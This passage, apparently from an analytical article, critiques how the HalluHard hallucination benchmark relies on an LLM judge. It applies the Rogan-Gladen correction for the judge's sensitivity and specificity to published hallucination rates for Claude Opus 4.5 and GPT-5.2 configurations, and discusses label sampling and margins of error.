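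Fan and colleagues could test for bias by regrading some of the answers with judges from other companies. A majority vote among judges would also help, though Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject a supported claim (a false alarm) or accept a hallucinated one (a miss). Two numbers describe how well it avoids them:

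- **Sensitivity** is the share of hallucinated claims that the judge rejects.
- **Specificity** is the share of supported claims that it accepts.

An agreement rate combines sensitivity and specificity, so it can mislead when most claims fail. If the students had rejected 80% of the claims, a judge that rejected everything would agree with them 80% of the time, even though its specificity would be zero. Fan and colleagues do not report how many claims the students rejected or how many of the judge's disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses.

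With the split, they could correct the published rates. The judge's rejections consist of the hallucinations it catches and the supported claims it wrongly rejects, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and tests it on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought the estimated win rates closer to the human ones for all six chatbots.

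Suppose that the sensitivity and specificity of HalluHard's judge are both 87.9%. Correcting for the judge's errors then lowers the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 with search on research questions from 29.6% to (0.296 − 0.121) / 0.758, or about 23%. The next table applies this correction to four configurations and adds two extreme cases, in which the judge misjudges 12.1% of each model's claims and all the mistakes are of one kind. Fan and colleagues make none of these corrections.

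| Model (research set) | Published rate | Sensitivity and specificity both 87.9% | All mistakes are false alarms | All mistakes are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 23% | 17.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 53% | 40.5% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 83% | 63.2% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 95% | 71.9% | 96.1% |

If the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate are equal, its mistakes pull every hallucination rate toward 50% and make models look more alike than they are. Correcting for this increases the benefit of search for Claude from 54 points to about 72. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2-thinking with search also looks solid, because their ranges barely overlap and the order could change only if nearly all the mistakes were misses for Claude and false alarms for GPT.

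The level of each rate is much less certain. Fan and colleagues describe more false alarms than misses among the disagreements. If that pattern holds overall, the published rates would be somewhat too high, but a few chosen examples are not enough to establish the proportion of false alarms to misses.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity cannot both be 87.9% for every model, either. Nine of the 17 configurations have a research rate above 87.9%, and the formula gives these a true rate of more than 100%. GPT-5-nano's rate of 96.9%, for example, becomes 112%. The judge must therefore catch nearly all of GPT-5-nano's hallucinations. It may well miss more hallucinations from a model with search, because an invented paper is easier to spot than a slight exaggeration of a real one.

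Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that if a judge's accuracy differs between two models, applying the same correction to both can make the comparison worse. In one test, Mistral Large judged biology answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In the biology tests, a shared correction could put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence. HalluHard's judge would score about 0.76 on this measure under the equal-accuracy assumption, so any distortion should be much smaller. However, ten answers are too few to show whether the judge's accuracy is stable across models.

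The small number of human labels also limits the precision of a corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. If the students had rejected half of 99 claims, the margin on Claude's corrected 23% would be about 10 points either way, even if all the claims were independent. Grading more claims automatically would hardly reduce this margin, because only a small part of it comes from the sample of up to 1,500 claims that the judge graded.

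More human labels would reduce the uncertainty, especially if the researchers chose which claims to label separately for each model. For Claude with search, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. If the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, people should label more than twice as many supported claims as hallucinated ones, by Lee and colleagues' approximation. For Claude without search, they should label about five hallucinated claims for every supported one.
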